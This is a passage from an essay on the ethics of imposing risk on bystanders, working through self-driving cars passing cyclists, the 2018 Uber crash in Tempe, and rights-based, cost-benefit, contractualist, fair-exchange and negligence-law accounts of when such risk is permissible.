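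The rescue centre avoids most of this difficulty. Suppose each accident has three victims. Someone who is equally likely to be any of the six has a 1 in 6 chance of rescue if the centre always goes to the first accident, and a 1 in 4 chance if it always goes to the second. Before the accidents happen, everyone therefore has a reason to prefer the risk-neutral policy of going to the second. Passengers and cyclists are not interchangeable in this way.

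### What a risk-neutral designer still has to decide

Thoma's cases weigh lives against lives. Most driving decisions weigh a small risk of injury against convenience, and risk neutrality doesn't determine how much convenience it takes to outweigh an injury. A self-driving car's objective, Thoma notes, has to balance speed, fuel and safety according to their importance, so somebody has to choose how much weight each one gets.

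For the car behind the cyclist, with the passenger's time worth $20 an hour, the choice has large effects.

| Cost assigned to a serious injury | Longest time the car waits |
|---|---|
| $150,000 | 54 seconds |
| $1.5 million | 9 minutes |
| $15 million | 90 minutes |

All three cars are risk neutral. When a designer assigns the lowest figure instead of the middle one, the effect is the same as when a passenger counts the cyclist at a tenth of full weight. So a company can truthfully describe its cars as risk neutral while giving bystanders very little protection.

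Companies also have a financial interest in the answer, because faster cars may attract more customers, while the company pays for injuries only to the extent that courts, insurers and lost sales make it pay. If it expects to bear a third of the cost, it will count the $3 of expected harm as $1 and want its cars to pass after waiting three minutes instead of nine. Regulators, unlike companies, do not earn money from each trip, although they may want to attract the industry.

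Clatterbuck and colleagues think that alignment should respect developers' attitudes to risk as well as users', because developers have so much at stake. That is plausible when a company risks its own money and reputation, for example by investing in a product that cautious customers might reject. But its willingness to take commercial risks doesn't justify exposing a cyclist to a greater chance of injury.

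### Developers' duties to society

Clatterbuck and colleagues base developers' duty of care on a British negligence case, *Donoghue v Stevenson*, which requires people to take reasonable care not to injure anyone they should foresee their acts affecting. They apply this duty mainly to users, but it also fits the cyclist. In their example, someone who knowingly drives with bad brakes is reckless, while someone who never has the brakes checked is negligent. Developers can avoid negligence by testing how their systems behave with different attitudes to risk, over short and long periods, and publishing the results. It is harder to say how much risk counts as reckless, and they let the threshold depend on the stakes and the setting.

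Guardrails on users' attitudes to risk can stop people from using agents recklessly, but a well-meaning user can also cause harm. Clatterbuck and colleagues imagine someone very averse to being late, whose self-driving car goes 30 miles an hour over the speed limit because that gives the best chance of arriving on time. The user is extremely cautious, but only about lateness. Developers who checked only that users' settings were cautious would miss the danger, so they also need to check what the caution applies to.

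Some harms come from many agents acting at once. If bold agents compete for limited goods, cautious people may have to take risks they dislike or go without. Clatterbuck and colleagues compare this to Chicago traffic that moves 20 miles an hour over the limit, where careful drivers speed because driving much slower than everyone else is dangerous. Agents that are better at getting mortgages or concert tickets could also widen inequality if mainly richer people have them.

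A few companies may end up making decisions that millions of people used to make separately. If a company's software is riskier than voters like, they can't vote the company out as they could a president. This is a good reason for public bodies to set the limits on risks to bystanders, even if developers know more about their own machines.

### The 2018 Uber crash

On the night of 18 March 2018, a car that Uber was using to test self-driving software killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The most detailed account is the US National Transportation Safety Board's report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

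The car's sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software kept changing its classification of her between a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object, and each time it disregarded her earlier movements. Uber had not designed it to account for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk. The software registered an emergency 1.2 seconds before the impact but, as Uber had designed it to do, delayed braking for a second. By then the hardest braking Uber allowed could not prevent the collision, so the car only sounded an alert and began to slow gradually. It was travelling at 39 miles an hour when it hit her.

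Uber told investigators that it had added the delay to keep false alarms from making the car brake or swerve violently. This was a real concern, since another vehicle had hit the test car from behind in 25 of 37 earlier crashes and incidents involving Uber's self-driving test cars, although the NTSB does not attribute these to false alarms. After Herzberg's death, Uber removed the delay and let the cars brake hard even when that would only make a collision less severe. It reported no increase in false alarms at its new maximum test speed of 25 miles an hour. The extra caution therefore seems to have had little downside, at least at low speeds.

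Uber had also disabled Volvo's built-in emergency braking whenever Uber's software was driving, partly because the two systems' radars could interfere with each other. The NTSB wrote that Volvo's system "might have prevented or at least mitigated" the crash. Clatterbuck and colleagues put this more strongly, reporting that the NTSB thought the system would probably have prevented it. In simulations that assumed ideal sensors, Volvo's system avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variations and reduced the impact speed to less than 10 miles an hour in the other three.

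In late 2017, Uber cut the number of people supervising each test car from two to one. It told the NTSB that the change let it test more cars and that a new tablet had made the work simple enough for one person.

The remaining supervisor, Rafaela Vasquez, had completed the route 73 times in self-driving mode, while Uber's fleet had travelled it about 50,000 times. If such a route caused one death in 50,000 trips, a driver who made 73 trips would have only about a 0.15 per cent chance of encountering it. A driver is unlikely to notice a risk that small, but a company running a fleet should look for it. Uber knew that people jaywalked, because it already trained its drivers to watch for them.

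Clatterbuck and colleagues relay Vasquez's account that her personal phone was only playing a television show while she looked at a work phone. The NTSB's evidence makes this hard to accept. She told its investigators that her work phone was on the passenger seat and that she had been using the car's tablet. The tablet recorded no such use, and video showed that she spent 34 per cent of the time the car was moving on public roads looking down towards the place where she had put a phone.

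The NTSB named Vasquez's distraction by her personal phone as the probable cause and found that an attentive driver would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. It also found that Uber's poor safety culture contributed, because Uber rarely checked its drivers and did too little about automation complacency, the tendency to stop paying attention to a machine that usually works. The other factors it listed were Arizona's weak oversight of testing and Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs. Clatterbuck and colleagues are right that Uber made the crash more likely, but they are too quick to reduce the driver's share of responsibility.

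In March 2019 a county prosecutor found "no basis for criminal liability" for Uber, which had already settled with Herzberg's family (Fortune, 2019). The prosecutor gave no further reasons, according to the law firm Jones Day (2019). Prosecutors did charge Vasquez, the backup driver, with negligent homicide. She pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years of supervised probation (NHPR, 2023).

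Uber decided how much risk its test cars would impose and stood to profit from the testing, while Herzberg bore the risk without agreeing to it. Only the safety driver faced charges. The driver's inattention does not excuse the company, because a company that relies on human attention should plan for people to get distracted. If prosecutors hold only the safety driver responsible, companies have less reason to pay for a second safety driver or a better braking system.

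### Rules for software agents

In Tempe, the alert came 0.2 seconds before the impact. A developer of software agents could create a similar problem by having an agent ask for its user's approval just before it does something irreversible. Clatterbuck and colleagues warn that companies may be tempted to do this to avoid liability. They hold that approval is genuine only if users have the information and attention they need to judge the plan.

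Developers also publish rules for how their models should behave. The October 2025 version of OpenAI's *Model Spec* combines root-level rules with defaults that users or developers can override. OpenAI gives the example of an assistant that is told to clean up a user's desktop and deletes all of the user's files. To reduce such risks, OpenAI wants the assistant to follow a chain of command that determines whose instructions take priority.

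In *Our approach to the Model Spec*, OpenAI also includes bystanders in its goal to "prevent our models from causing serious harm to users or others". OpenAI explains that the preamble containing this goal is not a direct instruction to the model, so a bystander's protection depends on the more specific rules, particularly those that users cannot override.

Anthropic relies more on the model's judgement. *Claude's Constitution* acknowledges that clear rules are more predictable and harder to manipulate, but favours "cultivating good judgment and sound values that can be applied contextually". Anthropic wants its model, Claude, to balance helping the people it works with against "avoiding broader harms", and generally to put ethical conduct above helpfulness when they conflict. So a user's instruction does not settle whether Claude should endanger someone else.

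Aims such as preventing serious harm and showing good judgement do not specify how likely a harm must be before an agent should refuse or check first. Suppose a user tells an agent to delete old records from a server that several firms share. Checking who owns them would take 20 minutes of the user's time, worth about $7. If deleting them without checking has a 1 in 10,000 chance of destroying another firm's records, worth $500,000, the expected harm is $50, and an impartial, risk-neutral agent would check. At 1 in 100,000, the expected harm is $5, and the agent would delete the records without checking.

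Each user would see almost no danger in the second case. A developer whose agents carried out a million such deletions should expect ten firms to lose their records, and many more if the agents shared a flaw. The developer could require every agent to make a backup before deleting anything on a shared server, which would protect the other firms with little inconvenience to each user.

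## When a risk may be imposed without consent

A developer whose agents delete records without checking can expect some firms to lose records, though those firms never agreed to the risk. Requiring consent from everyone exposed to a risk would not work, because any resident of a town could then stop everyone else from driving there (*Risk*, Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2007). Philosophers have therefore looked for conditions under which people may endanger others without their consent. The main theories are based on rights, total costs and benefits, the objections each person could raise, and fair exchange.

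The car behind the cyclist is a useful test of all these theories. Passing carries an expected harm of $3. Under most of the theories, the car may not pass if doing so saves the passenger only 40 seconds. The theories differ on whether it may pass to avoid the longer delay of 13.5 minutes, which costs the passenger $4.50.

### A right not to be put at risk

Most people believe they have a right not to be injured by others. In 1974 the philosopher Robert Nozick asked how small a chance of injury would also violate that right. If any chance does, the right forbids nearly every action. Holm (2016) calls this the Paralysis Problem in *A Right Against Risk Imposition and the Problem of Paralysis*. Smith (2024), in *Probability, Normalcy, and the Right Against Risk Imposition*, gives the example of making toast, which creates a chance, perhaps one in billions, of a fire that kills a neighbour.

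One solution is to limit the right to risks above some threshold. Smith supposes, for illustration, a threshold of 1 in 500,000. This equals the cyclist's risk of 2 in a million, so the car would not infringe the cyclist's right even if it passed only to save 40 seconds. Nozick doubted that rights theorists could defend such a threshold. They hold that stealing even a single pin violates the owner's rights. Since they set no minimum for harms that are certain, it is hard to see why they should set one for probabilities.

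A threshold also doesn't account for how risks add up. In an example Smith takes from McCarthy's *Rights, Explanation, and Risks* (1997), someone can dump a toxic chemical in a pond, with a 1 in 1,000 chance of harming the neighbour who shares it, or in a river, with a 1 in a million chance of harming each of a million people downstream. Using the river is far more dangerous overall, with about a 63 per cent chance of harming at least one person, yet under the illustrative threshold only using the pond infringes anyone's right.

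A fleet of cars raises the same difficulty. If it passes a million cyclists, there is about an 86 per cent chance that it will injure at least one of them, even though no single pass exceeds the threshold. The risk can also build up for one person. If five cars pass a commuter on each of 250 working days, the commuter's yearly risk is about 1 in 400, yet none of those passes infringes the commuter's right.

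McCarthy instead keeps the right against all risks but denies that rights are absolute. Suppose someone will die without a drug that belongs to an absent neighbour, who has plenty of it. Taking a little is permissible, but it still infringes the neighbour's right, which explains why the taker owes compensation. McCarthy borrows from the philosopher Judith Thomson the idea that an infringement is permissible if the good it does sufficiently outweighs the burden on the right's holder. For a risk, the burden is the harm multiplied by its probability, so a 1 in 10 chance of a ten-unit harm is as great a burden as a certain one-unit harm. Everyday activities impose such small burdens that very little good is enough to justify them. Speeding normally does too little good to justify its risk, though getting a critically injured person to hospital may be enough.

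On this view, the car infringes the cyclist's right whenever it passes, and the burden is worth $3. Saving $0.22 cannot justify that, and although saving $4.50 might, McCarthy thinks the good probably has to be much greater than the burden. If it had to be three times as great, the car could pass only when doing so would save at least 27 minutes, worth $9. McCarthy gives no figure, and without one the theory doesn't determine whether the car may pass.

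Critics object that this makes rights too easy to override. If making toast infringes the neighbour's rights, then a wish for toast is enough to override them, and many philosophers think of rights as claims that such small pleasures can never outweigh. The objection is weaker in the cyclist's case, because the risk to the cyclist is thousands of times greater than the risk to the neighbour, and it would not be odd for a cyclist to regard a close pass as an infringement.

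It is harder to explain why some small risks seem much worse than others of the same size. McCarthy considers someone who drives for pleasure every Sunday and imposes a 1 in a million risk of death on Jones, who lives near the road. Playing Russian roulette on Jones, with one bullet in a million chambers, would impose the same risk and might give the same pleasure, but most people would forbid it. McCarthy suggests that intentions make the difference, because only the roulette player means to endanger Jones.

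Smith replies with the example of a man whose toaster is broken. Someone offers him toast if he will play low-risk Russian roulette on his neighbour, and he agrees. He wants only the toast, but his action is hardly better than if he had wanted to create the risk. The reply seems right, and it applies to a company that lets its cars pass cyclists closely to attract customers. The company cannot excuse the risk by saying that it never wanted to endanger the cyclists.

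Smith proposes that risk depends on how abnormal the harm would be, as well as on its probability. A toaster fire would need a special explanation, such as a wiring fault, but a revolver firing when the loaded chamber comes up would not. A car passing close to a cyclist can pose either kind of risk. A crash caused by a sudden sensor failure would be abnormal. But cyclists often swerve around potholes, so if the car left too little room for that, a crash would need no special explanation.

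Thomson herself, as McCarthy notes, argued against a general right not to be put at risk. In one of her cases, a woman lights her stove and accidentally causes her neighbour's death. Thomson holds that the woman ought not to have caused the death, although it was permissible to light the stove. By the same reasoning, the cars would infringe the rights only of the cyclists they injure. This avoids paralysis, but a car has to choose before anyone knows whether it will cause an injury, so a right not to be injured can't guide its choice.

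Holm finds serious practical problems with both the threshold and the view that rights may be infringed so long as every infringement creates a duty to compensate. In the case of the cars, if exposure alone created that duty, the passenger might owe every cyclist $3, and finding each cyclist would cost more than that. Holm concludes that paralysis seems fatal to the right unless someone can say where the threshold lies. Steigleder (2012), in *Risk and Rights*, is more hopeful and looks for principles that also respect the rights of the people who impose risks, since a ban on all risk would leave them unable to act. Such principles would still require some way of comparing a passenger's claim to travel freely with a cyclist's claim to safety.

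### Adding up costs and benefits

Cost-benefit analysis adds up everyone's expected gains and losses and permits an action if the total is positive. The car may therefore pass to avoid the longer delay, for a net gain of $1.50, but not to save 40 seconds. The method has no threshold to defend and treats one pass and a million passes alike.

It also suits a world where nearly every harm begins as a risk. *On Ex Ante Contractualism* (Rüger 2018) quotes the legal scholar Barbara Fried, who points out that no act is certain in advance to harm anyone. Even a gun aimed at someone's head can misfire. A theory that rules out weighing small chances of serious harm against ordinary benefits would therefore give little guidance in real life.

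The method places no limit on what one person may lose for the sake of others. *Risk Ethics* objects that a large enough gain to one person can justify any loss to another, and that the method does not distinguish between taking a serious risk for one's own benefit and imposing that risk on someone else. Many small gains can add up to the same effect as one large gain. At the values used here, saving seven million passengers 40 seconds each is worth about $1.56 million, which is enough to justify an action that is certain to seriously injure one cyclist.

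A related complaint is that the losers get nothing. Economists often ask only whether the winners could compensate the losers and still be better off. The passengers could, but the test does not require them to. A law could require payment, which would meet the complaint as far as money can. But such a law would need a justification other than the total of gains and losses, which is the same whether or not the passengers pay.

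Defenders can reply that people who lose from one policy gain from another. If a society adopts every policy whose total gains exceed its total losses, most people should gain overall during their lifetimes. This is plausible for someone who cycles on some days and rides in cars on others. But someone who only cycles could lose from every policy that favours cars.

Some philosophers still defend cost-benefit analysis. Bognar's *Trading off lives and livelihoods* argues against replacing it with contractualism in decisions about lockdowns and other public health restrictions. Contractualism appeals to people who find it intolerable that seven million trivial gains could outweigh a serious injury.

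### Objections from one person at a time

According to the philosopher T. M. Scanlon's contractualism, an action is right if it follows a principle that nobody could reasonably reject. People may object only on their own behalf, so their objections cannot be added together. Rüger illustrates this with a choice between saving Ann from a fatal illness and sparing any number of other people a mild headache. Contractualists would save Ann, because no one with a headache has an objection as strong as hers. For the same reason, saving seven million passengers 40 seconds each would not justify an action that is certain to injure a cyclist.

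Risk complicates this because a person's objection looks very different before and after an accident. *Ex ante* contractualists judge objections by people's chances before anyone knows the outcome, while *ex post* contractualists judge them by what actually happens to people.

The philosopher Johann Frick defends the *ex ante* version in *Contractualism and social risk* (2015). In one of his examples, which Rüger retells, a virus will kill a million children. One vaccine will save them all but leave each with a paralysed leg. Another gives each child a 99.9 per cent chance of full health and a 0.1 per cent chance of death. *Ex post*, the first is better, because the second will leave about 1,000 children dead, and they have a much stronger objection than children with a paralysed leg. *Ex ante*, the second is better for every child. If full health scores 10, life with a paralysed leg 8 and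 death 0, each child's expected score is 8 with the first vaccine and 9.99 with the second. Someone who cared about only one of the children, whichever one it was, would pick the second vaccine.

Now suppose a company must set a rule for a million passes, each with a different passenger and cyclist and each avoiding the longer delay. The cars will injure about two of the cyclists.

| | Strongest objection to passing | Strongest objection to waiting | Rule |
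|---|---|---|---|
| *Ex ante* | $3, from each of the million cyclists | $4.50, from each passenger | pass |
| *Ex post* | $1.5 million, from an injured cyclist | $4.50, from each passenger | wait |

Judged *ex ante*, by each person's prospects, all one million cyclists have the same objection, including the two who will end up in hospital, and it is weaker than the passengers' objection to losing a quarter of an hour. *Ex post* objections depend on what actually happens to each person, so each of the two injured cyclists has a stronger objection than any passenger, even though they are so few and nobody can identify them beforehand.

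The company would find it harder to justify itself to these two cyclists than a doctor would to the parents of a child who died. The doctor could say the second vaccine had been the best choice for their child, but the company cannot say passing was in either cyclist's interest, only that the passenger had more at stake.

With one passenger and one cyclist, the *ex ante* view gives the same answer as cost-benefit analysis, but the two can diverge when there are more people on one side. If a self-driving bus with 30 passengers waits behind a cyclist for 40 seconds, the passengers lose $6.67 in total. This is more than the $3 expected harm to the cyclist from being passed, so cost-benefit analysis would let the bus pass. The *ex ante* view makes it wait, because no single passenger loses more than $0.22. The *ex ante* view can also be worse for cyclists. Suppose a car with one passenger comes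 up behind a race with 100 cyclists and would put each of them at the usual risk by passing. The total expected harm is $300, but the *ex ante* view lets the car pass to save $4.50, because no single cyclist has an objection worth more than $3.

Frick accepts that his view can go too far in this way. He imagines that a mine's owners can either rescue one trapped miner, Jones, or spend the money on making the mine safer for others, whose risk of death would fall from 3 per cent to 1 per cent. No other miner's claim is as strong as Jones's. But with 1,000 other miners the improvements would save about 20 lives, and Frick thinks that preventing enough expected deaths can justify leaving Jones. He therefore supplements contractualism with a concern for people's overall well-being. Rüger objects that *ex post* contractualists could do the same, and that a theory is not worth much on its own if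 it has to be supplemented whenever it gives the wrong answer.

Rüger's main objection is that the *ex ante* view gives too much weight to ignorance. In Rüger's example, a villain has put 26 hostages in separate glass boxes, one of which has weaker glass than the rest. He will shoot either at the weak box, killing the hostage inside, or at the other 25. Their glass will stop the bullets, but those hostages will be left slightly disfigured, at 9.5 on the scale of 10. If everyone can see that Zeta is in the weak box, contractualists will save her. If the boxes are opaque, each hostage has a 1 in 26 chance of being in the weak one. Shooting at the weak box then gives each hostage an expected score of 9.62, against 9.52 for shooting at the others, so the *ex ante* view sacrifices whoever is in the weak box. Rüger sees no reason why making the glass opaque should change whether that hostage is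 saved.

A car company could face a similar situation. Suppose it learns that its cars cannot detect one rare type of bicycle, that two of the million cyclists ride one, and that the cars will certainly injure those two when passing them. While the company does not know who they are, each cyclist's chance of injury is still 2 in a million, and the *ex ante* view allows the cars to pass. If it looks up the buyers' names, those two people have objections worth $1.5 million and the cars must wait, so the company has a reason not to look. Frick can partly answer this, because he excuses ignorance only where finding out would be a greater burden than anyone could fairly expect, and a list of buyers is easy to get. But if the shops had kept no records, his view would allow the company to knowingly let its cars hit two people.

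Steuwer (2021), in *Contractualism, Complaints, and Risk*, tries to repair the *ex ante* view by reducing objections only for objective risk, not for ignorance about who will be hurt. The two riders would then have their full objections even if nobody knew who they were. *Why Contractualism Cannot Accept Equal Treatment for Equal Statistical Loss* similarly gives priority to positions that some actual person certainly occupies, such as that of a rider the cars cannot detect, over positions that may turn out to be empty. Both proposals handle the rare bicycles well, but objective risk is harder to find in an ordinary pass. If a cyclist swerves because of a pothole that is already there, the risk may exist only because the car doesn't know about the pothole. Rüger also doubts that purely objective probabilities exist.

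The *ex post* view, by contrast, seems to forbid too much. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on contractualism describes Bob, who benefits all his life from living in a city where people drive, until a driver who has done nothing wrong kills him while he is walking his dog. His death is worse for him than a ban on driving would have been for anyone, so he could reject any rule that permitted driving. Holm (2018), in *The Luckless and the Doomed*, still considers the view a live option and looks for ways to make it less restrictive.

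One way is to allow for the chance that nobody gets hurt, as Rüger does when discussing the miners. If contractualists simply multiply the strongest objection by the chance that somebody will have it, the answer oddly depends on how many passes the company considers at once. For a single pass, the injured cyclist's objection shrinks to $3 and the car may go ahead. For a rule that covers two passes, the chance of an injury doubles, so the objection is worth $6 and both cars must wait. For a million passes, it is worth about $1.3 million.

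Compensation offers another way to justify imposing a risk without consent. Endörfer, in *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions*, argues that the *ex ante* view cannot explain why victims of risky practices should be compensated. On that view, the injured cyclist's only objection is the $3 one, which was answered before the accident. On the *ex post* view, compensation weakens the victim's objection, so Endörfer thinks that view is less prohibitive than critics suppose. But the payment would have to make up for almost the whole injury. If it made up for 90 per cent, the remaining $150,000 would still outweigh any passenger's delay.

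Scanlon defended *ex post* justification in 1998 but later changed his mind, crediting an early version of Frick's article. Others combine the two views in response to cases like Frances Kamm's ambulances, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also describes. Many people would let a city's ambulances speed if this saved five patients for every pedestrian killed, but would not let the city forbid a driver to brake for a pedestrian in the road, even if stopping meant the five patients in the ambulance would die.

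Lenman (2008), in *Contractualism and risk imposition*, thinks contractualism is in some ways well placed to explain why people might accept a risk of harm that nobody could directly inflict on them. But he finds "directly" hard to define, especially for those who doubt that intentions matter. A combined view still yields sensible rules for a self-driving car. A company could adopt a general rule that allowed the car to pass cyclists in some cases, but the car would have to brake, whatever the delay, once a cyclist had fallen in front of it.

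### Fair exchange

Bob at least gained something from other people's driving. The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson, who wrote the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on risk, builds a theory on this point. He holds that everyone has a *prima facie* right not to be exposed to risk by others, which stands unless something overrides it. He calls the question of when something does override it the exemption problem. Part of his answer is reciprocity. If one person may endanger another by driving, the other may do the same in return.

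People exchange many different kinds of risk and benefit, so Hansson extends the idea to society as a whole. People may expose someone to a risk if the wider system in which they exchange risks and benefits is equitable and that person gains from it. The cyclist must therefore gain too, however much the passengers gain.

Some cyclists would benefit overall from a practice that puts them at risk. Suppose a cyclist also travels in self-driving cars, which save them $4.50 each time the car passes another cyclist. Each time a car passes them on their bicycle, it costs them $3 in expected harm. They break even if they are in the passing car twice for every three times they are passed on the bicycle, and they gain if they are in the car more often than that. Because this kind of justification doesn't offset one person's loss with another's gain, it also satisfies *ex ante* contractualists.

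Ruth, a pedestrian who never rides in a self-driving car, is a harder case. She lives on a lane without a pavement, where such cars pass her 100 times a year. Each pass carries the same 2 in a million risk of serious injury, so her expected harm is $300 a year. Suppose the cars also save her $100 a year on deliveries. She is still $200 a year worse off than if they didn't use the lane.

The answer changes if the cars have replaced human drivers. If each human driver had imposed a risk of 3 in a million, Ruth's expected harm would have been $450 a year, and with the cheaper deliveries she is now $250 better off. Whether the system meets Hansson's condition therefore depends on what it is compared with. The comparison with human drivers is relevant when a city decides whether to allow the cars at all. It cannot justify every close pass, because the cars could wait behind Ruth and make her safer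 still. If passengers get all the savings from not waiting, the system may be inequitable even if she gains from it.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses a similar problem for contractualists. Falling debris from an aeroplane kills Jeb, an Amish farmer who lives under a flight path but wants nothing to do with modern life. The suggested reply is that Jeb, like everyone else, benefits from living in a society where people may pursue their own aims even when this imposes small risks on others. Ruth may benefit from that freedom too, for example by heating her house with a wood stove. But an argument this general could justify almost any small risk. It might explain why people may drive along Ruth's lane, but not why they may pass her closely to save time.

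Ruth's reason for staying out of the cars also matters. Hansson allows that an equitable system may have to remove or compensate for inequalities caused by disease and disability. If Ruth walks because she is blind, a city could subsidise her journeys in the same cars that endanger her, which would give her a real share in the exchange. If she prefers walking, subsidised journeys are worth nothing to her, and cars that drive more slowly or wait longer would do more good.

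Ruth may have no say in an exchange even if she profits from it. Douglas, Lacey and Howard (2025), whose examples of AI systems include robotaxis, ask whether each affected person makes decisions about a risk, benefits from it or bears it. They argue that people who bear a risk they cannot influence depend on the decision-makers, who may come to dominate them. Ruth could receive $250 worth of benefits a year and still have no way to object when the company changed how closely its cars passed.

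### When nobody gets hurt

If the cars pass a million cyclists, about 999,998 will get home unharmed, and most will never know how large a risk they faced. Philosophers disagree about whether the risk itself harms them. In *Can a risk of harm itself be a harm?*, Rowe gives the example of Beth, who drives home drunk and narrowly misses Adam, a pedestrian who never notices her. Beth wrongs Adam on several plausible accounts, but the dispute is about whether she also harms him.

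Claire Finkelstein, John Oberdiek and Adriana Placani think that imposing a risk can be a harm in itself. As Smith explains, one argument for this view appeals to people's interests and another to their autonomy. Finkelstein holds that a good chance of avoiding injury is part of a person's welfare, so lowering that chance makes the person worse off. Oberdiek compares a risk to a trap, which leaves people with fewer safe places to walk even if nobody steps in it.

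The legal philosopher Stephen Perry denies that risk is itself a harm. Adam's risk is roughly how often people in situations like his get hurt, and it is unclear how belonging to that group could set back the interests of someone who is never hurt. Treating risk as a harm could also lead to double counting. If exposure did $3 worth of harm to each of the million cyclists, the total would be $3 million, on top of the $3 million from the two expected injuries. Anyone who thinks exposure is a harm therefore has to value it separately from the injury it might lead to, and probably at much less than $3 per cyclist.

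Imposing a risk is easier to describe as a wrong than as a harm. Douglas and colleagues point out that driving recklessly may be wrong even if it damages nothing, and that describing the risk as a harm does not adequately explain why. Smith's clearest case is a man who spins the cylinder of a revolver, aims at a sleeping person and pulls the trigger on an empty chamber. The victim feels no fear and suffers no injury. Yet a witness could have used force to stop the man, and the state may punish him afterwards, and neither has to show that the sleeper is worse off.

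A regulator can likewise order a company to make its cars leave more room for cyclists without first deciding whether earlier passes harmed them. The dispute matters more for compensation. If exposure is a harm, all one million cyclists may have a claim against the company, but if it is only a wrong, the claims for damages may belong to just the two who were injured.

Not every risk is a wrong. Oberdiek's book, which Jotwell reviews, sets out a right against risk and uses contractualist reasoning to determine how much risk is permissible. On such an account, the unharmed cyclists are wronged only if they could reasonably have rejected the rule for cars passing them.

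### Where a personal risk attitude could matter

A theory can permit the pass without relying on anyone's own attitude to risk. A right with a fixed threshold sets the same limit for everybody. McCarthy's version also leaves personal attitudes out, because it measures the burden by multiplying the harm by its probability, which is the risk-neutral method. One could use the cyclist's own attitude instead, but cautious people would then have stronger rights than bold ones, which fits badly with the idea that everyone has the same rights.

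Cost-benefit analysis can reflect people's attitudes to risk, because analysts often value safety by what people would pay for it, and cautious people will usually pay more. But if an analyst applies one average to a whole population, any one person has almost no influence on it. The method also leaves no room for extra caution about disasters once it has set a value on each life. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares a 1 in 1,000 chance of one death with a 1 in 100,000 chance of fifty deaths. The expected deaths are 0.001 and 0.0005, so a regulator who follows the method must choose the second option, even if they particularly want to avoid mass casualties.

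In *ex ante* contractualism, attitudes to risk could change the answer. Frick measures people's claims by expected value, which again means k = 1. If contractualists gave the cyclist's possible injury more weight, the cyclist's objection would be worth $3 × k and would defeat the passenger's claim at any k above 1.5. But they would not normally use the individual cyclist's k. Scanlon asks what people in a given position generally have reason to want, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that contractualists can dismiss the objections of extremely risk-averse people as unreasonable. Contractualists could therefore adopt a shared standard of reasonable caution, with very little allowance for personal differences.

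*Ex post* contractualism seems to leave no room for people's attitudes to risk, because once they know what has happened, no risk remains. The complaints-based account in *Risk Attitudes and Justifiability to Each* is an exception, because under it Tom, the pedestrian who preferred to take the risk, may have a weaker complaint than Mara.

Hansson's condition gives the exposed person's attitude to risk the largest role if each person judges what works to their own advantage. A cyclist with k = 2.5 then needs five journeys in a passing car, rather than two, to make up for every three times a car passes them. But the city cannot run a separate system for each cyclist, so it has to choose a level of caution for cyclists in general.

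The passenger's attitude to risk matters much less. It can affect how much the passenger's own gains are worth. For instance, a cautious passenger may give heavy weight to the chance that waiting will make them miss a flight. None of the theories lets a passenger's boldness make the cyclist's possible injury count for less.

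## Limits set by law and safety standards

Judges, unlike philosophers, must decide how much caution is reasonable, because they have to rule on the case before them. Regulators and the committees that write safety standards must make the same decision when they approve a machine. The limits they set apply to everyone, however much risk the person acting is willing to take.

### The reasonable person

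In *Vaughan v Menlove* (1837), an English court held a landholder to the caution of a person of ordinary prudence. Menlove had built a haystack near his neighbour Vaughan's cottages. For five weeks people warned him that the hay could ignite by itself, and he answered that "he would chance it". The hay caught fire, and the fire spread through Menlove's barn and stables and destroyed the cottages. His lawyers argued that he had honestly used his best judgement. The court rejected this defence because a standard based on each person's judgement would be "as variable as the length of the foot of each individual".

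Menlove was willing to risk his own buildings too, whereas the passenger in the car behind the cyclist is protected from nearly all the risk. The court still gave Menlove's attitude no weight. English courts have since applied the same standard to people who could not meet it. In *Nettleship v Weston* (1971), the Court of Appeal held a learner on her third lesson to the standard of a competent, experienced driver.

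Under an objective standard, a court also doesn't need to work out why someone took a risk, such as whether a passenger who wanted to pass the cyclist was bold, selfish or misinformed. It compares the pass with what a prudent person would have done, given what such a person would have believed about the danger.

### The Hand formula

"Ordinary prudence" doesn't tell anyone how long to wait behind a bicycle. The best-known attempt to make it more exact comes from *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), a case about a barge that broke loose in New York Harbor, hit a tanker and sank while the worker who should have been aboard was ashore. Judge Learned Hand compared the burden of a precaution (B) with the probability of an accident without it (P) multiplied by the size of the loss (L). Someone who skips the precaution is negligent if

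B < P × L

In the cyclist's case, the precaution is to wait. Passing would be negligent if the wait were 40 seconds, because waiting would cost the passenger $0.22, less than the expected harm of $3. It would not be negligent if the wait were 13.5 minutes, which would cost $4.50. The formula gives the cyclist full weight and is risk neutral (w = k = 1), and it gives the same results as cost-benefit analysis.

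Economists usually apply the formula to each possible precaution separately, which makes it stricter. Suppose the car could slow to a crawl beside the cyclist, losing 10 seconds but cutting the risk from 2 in a million to 0.5 in a million. Slowing costs about 6 cents and prevents $2.25 of expected harm, so passing at full speed would be negligent even when the alternative to passing is a 13.5-minute wait.

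A passenger could still manipulate the formula by overstating the burden if courts took the passenger's word for it. A court would be more likely to consider how much the delay would burden an ordinary traveller, with allowance for a real emergency. This limits the value a passenger can place on their own time, which personal settings did not do.

A prudent person may not be risk neutral, since most people in Holt and Laury's lottery experiments were not. If juries compare the driver with an ordinary careful person, they may find negligence where there is none under Hand's formula. American judges usually describe such a person to the jury without giving the formula, so the legal standard is probably somewhat more cautious than Hand's, though nobody has established exactly how cautious it is.

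The legal philosopher Gregory Keating objects to the formula itself. In *Reasonableness and Rationality in Negligence Theory* (1996), he distinguishes being rational, which means pursuing one's own ends efficiently, from being reasonable, which means limiting that pursuit on terms other people can fairly accept. It is rational for a person to accept a small risk of injury to save their own time. When one person saves the time and another bears the risk, Keating thinks the law should compare what each stands to lose as a free and equal person. He thinks a serious injury interferes with someone's life in a way that a delay does not. He later argued that people who impose significant risks of serious injury should often take more precautions than a cost-benefit test would require, up to the point where further precaution would threaten the activity.

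On this view the car should probably wait the full 13.5 minutes, because self-driving cars would remain useful if they sometimes did so. But that depends on how often the delay occurs. If every journey included three such waits, few people would use the cars. It also depends on whether the risk counts as significant, and a single pass is less obviously significant than a commuter's whole year of them. Keating's approach fits the moral difference between the passenger and the cyclist better than Hand's does, but it is much harder to program.

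### Paying for one-sided risks

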